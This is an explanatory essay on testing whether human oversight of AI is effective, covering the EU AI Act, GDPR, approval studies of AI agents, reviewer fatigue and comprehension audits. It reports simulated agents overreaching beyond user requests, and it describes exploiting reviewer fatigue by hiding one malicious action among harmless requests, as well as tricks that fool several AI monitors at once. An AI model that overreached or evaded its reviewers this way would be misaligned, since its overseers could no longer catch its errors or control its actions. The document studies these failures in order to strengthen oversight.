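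Human approval counts as oversight only if the reviewer responds to errors that matter. Someone who checks an AI agent's commands might reject every one with a spelling mistake but approve one that deletes customer records.

Because this test measures results rather than effort, a conscientious reviewer who never gets the relevant evidence will fail it. People can also feel thorough while missing a fault. In both cases, their approval is no better evidence that the output is right than a rubber stamp would be.

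### Four conditions for effective oversight

When a reviewer fails the test, we need to know why. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person must meet four conditions to reliably reduce risk. The last column of the table gives a possible way to measure each one.

| Condition | What it means | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
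| Causal power | The reviewer can change what happens | Reject a random sample of actions and count how many really stop |
| Epistemic access | The reviewer knows enough about the risk and what to do about it | Compare the catch rate with the normal display and with full records and unlimited time |
| Self-control | The reviewer can choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | Place the same errors early in some sessions and late in others |
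| Fitting intentions | The reviewer wants to reduce the risk | Randomly vary what a rejection costs the reviewer |

A reviewer can lack causal power even when the screen has a "reject" button. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the reviewer's objections. Recording only verdicts would not reveal this problem, because the reviewer could give the right verdict every time without stopping anything.

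Time limits can take away epistemic access. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops with experts in psychology and computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating.

Reviewers can become less committed to oversight when they have another job to do. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must check an AI for unfairness but must also invite only the candidates it ranks highest. They also suggest that people may avoid overriding an AI if they have to file a report each time. An experiment could require one group to explain rejections in writing, a second to explain approvals, and a third to explain neither. If the catch rate fell only in the group that had to explain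 rejections, the reviewers could see the errors but had a reason to let them pass.

The four conditions are better for diagnosing failures than for predicting success. One of them, epistemic access, means knowing enough about a risk to deal with it, so a reviewer who fully meets all four will succeed almost by definition. Sterz and colleagues leave "enough" vague on purpose, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of supervision. For any given system, someone still has to measure whether the reviewer knows enough.

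### What European law requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

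These rules don't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products under Annex I. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the original date for the Annex III rules.

Article 14 covers most of what Sterz and colleagues ask for. Override and stop functions give the reviewer causal power, and the rules on understanding and interpretation support epistemic access. Little in the article corresponds directly to fitting intentions. It also doesn't cover understanding the system's input, although a reviewer who can't see the input may be unable to tell that the output is wrong.

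The article sets no minimum catch rate. A provider could supply clear documentation, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button, and the reviewer might still approve everything. Sterz and colleagues argue that the word "effectively" in the article's first paragraph implies a minimum level of effectiveness, which courts will have to define. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the law, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A reviewer who is aware of the bias may still fail to resist it, and only a test of behaviour can show whether they do.

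Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Under the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), from an EU advisory body on data protection, an organisation can't avoid this rule just by having an employee sign every decision. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes their statement that an organisation can't escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement".

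Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) repeats the guidelines' test in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. Oversight must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. This is closer to the counterfactual test than Article 14 is, but it still describes the reviewer's position and conduct, not their results, so a qualified employee could meet it by reading every file and still miss every error.

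The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 to set out when automated decisions are permitted, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a draft compromise in the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appears to have dropped these changes.

Schwemer and Koivisto argue in *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that EU law presumes human oversight works and gives the overseer almost superhuman duties. They ask whether oversight should be judged by decision quality and error rates or by something else. If it is judged by error rates, the law might sometimes require a reviewer who makes decisions worse.

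### When deferring is the right policy

A reviewer who can't tell the AI's errors from its right answers does best by approving everything. Even a fairly capable reviewer can lower accuracy. If an AI is right on 97% of yes-or-no questions, a reviewer who catches half of its errors but rejects 5% of its right answers would reduce accuracy to about 93.7%.

Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that it is rational for people to turn their attention away from a reliable system. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, goes further for tasks where the truth eventually comes out, such as detecting bank fraud, and recommends measuring the human and the AI against the truth and using whichever predicts better.

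However, accuracy counts all mistakes equally. In a model of agent oversight, Turan assigns a penalty of 50 to letting through an action that should be blocked and 1 to stopping a safe one. Suppose letting through any of the three errors in our 100 outputs carries the penalty of 50.

| Reviewer | Accuracy | Cost per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 97% | 3 × 50 = 150 |
| Catches half of the errors, rejects 5% of right answers | 93.7% | 1.5 × 50 + 4.85 × 1 ≈ 80 |

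The reviewer who lowers accuracy by about three points also cuts the loss from errors nearly in half. Turan chose the 50-to-1 ratio, and a lower ratio would make deference look better. Whether deferring is rational therefore depends on how serious the errors are as well as how often they occur.

People can also defer to the AI on individual outputs and still oversee it. A manager might approve everything but check a random sample each week and stop approving if the AI's accuracy fell. An experiment could test for this by making the AI less accurate halfway through and counting how many more outputs people approve before they change their behaviour. If they never change it, they were not overseeing the AI, even in the first half, when approving everything was the best policy.

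If nobody monitors the AI's accuracy, a reviewer who always defers may even do harm, because other people may take the reviewer's signature as evidence that somebody checked.

### Reasons to keep a less accurate reviewer

A human who is less accurate than the AI may still have the right to decide. For example, whether an assistant should buy travel insurance for its user depends on what the user wants, and it is the user's money. The AI might predict the user's choice very well, but it would still need the user's permission. Experiments can test whether people's approvals match the preferences they stated beforehand, and whether the AI's wording changes those preferences, but they can't determine who should have the final say. Schwemer and Koivisto warn against assuming that it should always be a human, since that assumption can protect bad practices simply because people created them.

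Another reason for oversight is accountability, which Faas and colleagues list among the ethical grounds. But according to Sterz and colleagues, people are morally responsible only for what they have the power, knowledge and self-control to affect. A reviewer who lacks these may be blamed for a failure they could not have prevented, a situation the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish has called a "moral crumple zone".

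In a 1996 experiment by Mosier's team, cited by Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than those who had such a choice. These findings concern checking and feelings of responsibility, not whether someone deserves blame, which is a moral and legal question.

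It is much easier to test how well a human protects against errors that several AI systems share. Suppose three AI reviewers each miss 5% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss about one dangerous action in 8,000. If the same trick fools all of them, they miss one in 20. A person who catches 40% of those shared misses reduces the miss rate from 5% to 3%, even if they are much less accurate than the AI on everything else.

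To measure what human approval adds, researchers should collect errors or manipulative outputs that have already fooled several AI reviewers and count how many of them people catch. They should also count how many safe actions people reject, and test a different AI model in the person's place. Shi and colleagues found that two AI models' mistakes overlapped more with each other than with people's, which gives some reason to expect people to catch errors that AI reviewers miss. But manipulative outputs may fool people too.

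### What people approve when an agent asks

AI agents often ask for permission before they act, which makes their users reviewers. The preregistered study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well people review these requests. The analysis covered 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of emails, travel and purchases.

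The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had requested. Yan calls these "overreach". One group approved or denied every action. In another, an AI model allowed eight of the necessary actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that were overreach. The last group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and accessing private information.

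| | Approves every action | AI screens first | User sets rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Prompts about overreach that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreach blocked, with or without a prompt | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

People who decided on each action individually were not rubber-stamping. They allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the overreach, a difference of about 54 points. Their total approval rate was about 73%, but it would have been 61% if they had approved only the necessary actions. A company that saw only the 73% could easily have concluded that these users were more careful than they were.

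Setting rules beforehand gave people less protection, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved most of what the assistant asked for. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked only overreach, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". After statistical adjustment, the rule-setting group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with the AI-screening group was 14.5 points, but not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

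The 66.8% approval rate exaggerates the difference between the groups, because anyone who chose "never" for a category got no prompts about it. But this can't explain the difference in the last row of the table, which counts all overreach. A bigger concern is that Yan later recruited extra people for the rule-setting group alone, so not everyone was randomly assigned. The experiment also compared whole designs, so we can't tell whether people were more permissive because they wrote the rules.

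Some of the approved overreach may not have been a mistake. Between 84% and 100% of people asked to approve a call to the airport to confirm a flight said yes, and many would probably welcome such a call in real life. Excluding that action, people who were asked about each action still allowed about 32% of overreach, and those who had set rules allowed about 55%, including what their rules let through automatically. However, people may have been less careful because the money and messages weren't their own.

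Yan did not include an AI-alone arm, but we can partly reconstruct one from the screening model's decisions. If the assistant had refused everything the model referred to the user, it would have blocked all seven cases of overreach and three necessary actions, making 15 of 18 decisions right (83%). When people decided the referred actions, about 80% of decisions were right. They approved most of the three necessary actions but also an average of 3.2 cases of overreach. The marginal human contribution was therefore about −3 percentage points if both kinds of mistake count equally. However, the model was only flagging actions for review, and it might have flagged different ones if a flag had meant refusal.

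All three groups, including the one with the weakest protection, reported feeling highly in control, and their ratings did not differ reliably.

Developers of AI agents can collect approval rates from far more people than any experiment can. But a high rate in their logs would be as hard to interpret as the 97 approvals in the opening example, unless they knew how many proposed actions were harmful. Anthropic and OpenAI report how often people intervene in their agents' research work, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that this doesn't separate interventions by people who understand the work from those by people who only noticed that something failed.

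### Fatigue and limited attention

Approving the same kind of request repeatedly may make people careless. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call this approval fatigue. They argue that agents produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, while users are also trying to do their own work. Because the agent usually does well, users lose practice at the task and may be least prepared when they most need to intervene. This is a position paper that draws on other people's research and reports no new measurements.

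Yan's study doesn't provide much evidence about fatigue either, because participants finished in about 11 minutes. Those who approved every action spent an average of about eight seconds on each. Their decisions show that people can approve a lot of overreach before long-term fatigue has had time to develop.

Turan's study of fatigue is a simulation with no human participants. It assumes a perfect reviewer who starts to deteriorate after a certain number of requests:

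reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (requests reviewed − capacity)

The formula applies once the reviewer has passed their capacity, and reliability never falls below 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer would catch 70% of dangerous actions at the 40th request and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this to 125 agent actions, most of them deliberately difficult. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the best policy referred 64% of actions to the reviewer and let through 42% of dangerous actions, compared with 57% for a policy of referring every action. An attacker could exploit the simulated reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless requests. After 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time under a policy that referred nearly all routine actions.

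The simulation shows that more human review can make a system less safe if people tire in the way Turan assumes, but not that people actually tire this way. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. Turan also used language models with three different personalities to estimate how often reviewers disagree about risk, so that result doesn't describe people either. A human study could place the same dangerous actions at random points in a long session and fit the fatigue curve to the results.

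Some measured evidence of thinner review comes from software development. Bodkin and colleagues examined changes to open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, covering 54,000 to 162,000 accepted changes per quarter. A person other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, about the same share as in early 2024. For accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of changes, the share fell from about 50% to below 30%.

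Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Fatigue may have made reviewers less attentive, but there are other possible causes. The rate would halve if reviewers wrote the same number of comments on twice as much code, and cleaner code or automated reviewers could have reduced the need for human comments. Bodkin and colleagues treat the decline as suggestive.

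### Testing whether people understand the work

Catch rates are hard to measure for AI research because nobody has a complete list of the errors in a new experiment. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether the responsible people understand the work at all. By their account, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026. Under Anthropic's definition, a person supervises, corrects and approves such work but doesn't have to understand it.

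In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of work, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and study the code, results and records before telling the team. The team then gets short notice of a meeting, which might last 90 minutes and resembles a doctoral thesis defence. Team members may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers.

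At least one team member must be able to answer questions about each important part of the work. The team must thoroughly understand the design, the code and the reasons for its decisions, and know the results well. Nobody has to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field already knows. Auditors look for understanding the team had when it approved the work, so studying just before the audit shouldn't count.

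The team can pass, pass with conditions or fail. If it fails, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. Repeated failures can suspend a department's authority to release anything. Individuals should face no discipline, since people who fear punishment have more reason to hide what they don't know.

The auditors would check only a sample of the work. If they choose it at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

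1 − (1 − failure rate)^number of audits

If a quarter of the company's projects would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 5% would fail, the company needs 90 audits for the same chance. Even 17 passes in a row can't rule out a failure rate of around 16%.

An audit can reveal a lack of epistemic access even when the work contains no errors. Suppose an agent writes a correct data filter and a researcher approves it without knowing what it removes. A catch-rate test would not detect the researcher's lack of knowledge because there is no error to catch, but an auditor would discover it by asking which documents the filter excludes. That knowledge matters if the researcher later has to decide whether the same filter is safe for a different model.

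However, people who understand a system can still miss an error in it. A researcher might explain the filter perfectly and never notice that the agent applied it to the wrong dataset. Conversely, a programmer who can't explain an algorithm may still reject a faulty version because it fails a well-designed independent test. This programmer's approval would pass the counterfactual test for the errors the independent test can detect, even though Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless.

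Bodkin and colleagues have not yet piloted the audits, and they describe the grading rules as immature. They propose a first trial at a leading AI company without binding restrictions on its work. The same teams could also review copies of their own code with planted errors during the trial. If teams with better audit grades caught more of the errors, companies would have evidence that the audits measure something useful for oversight. If the grades didn't predict catch rates, passing an audit would show that people could explain their work, but not that they would notice errors in it.
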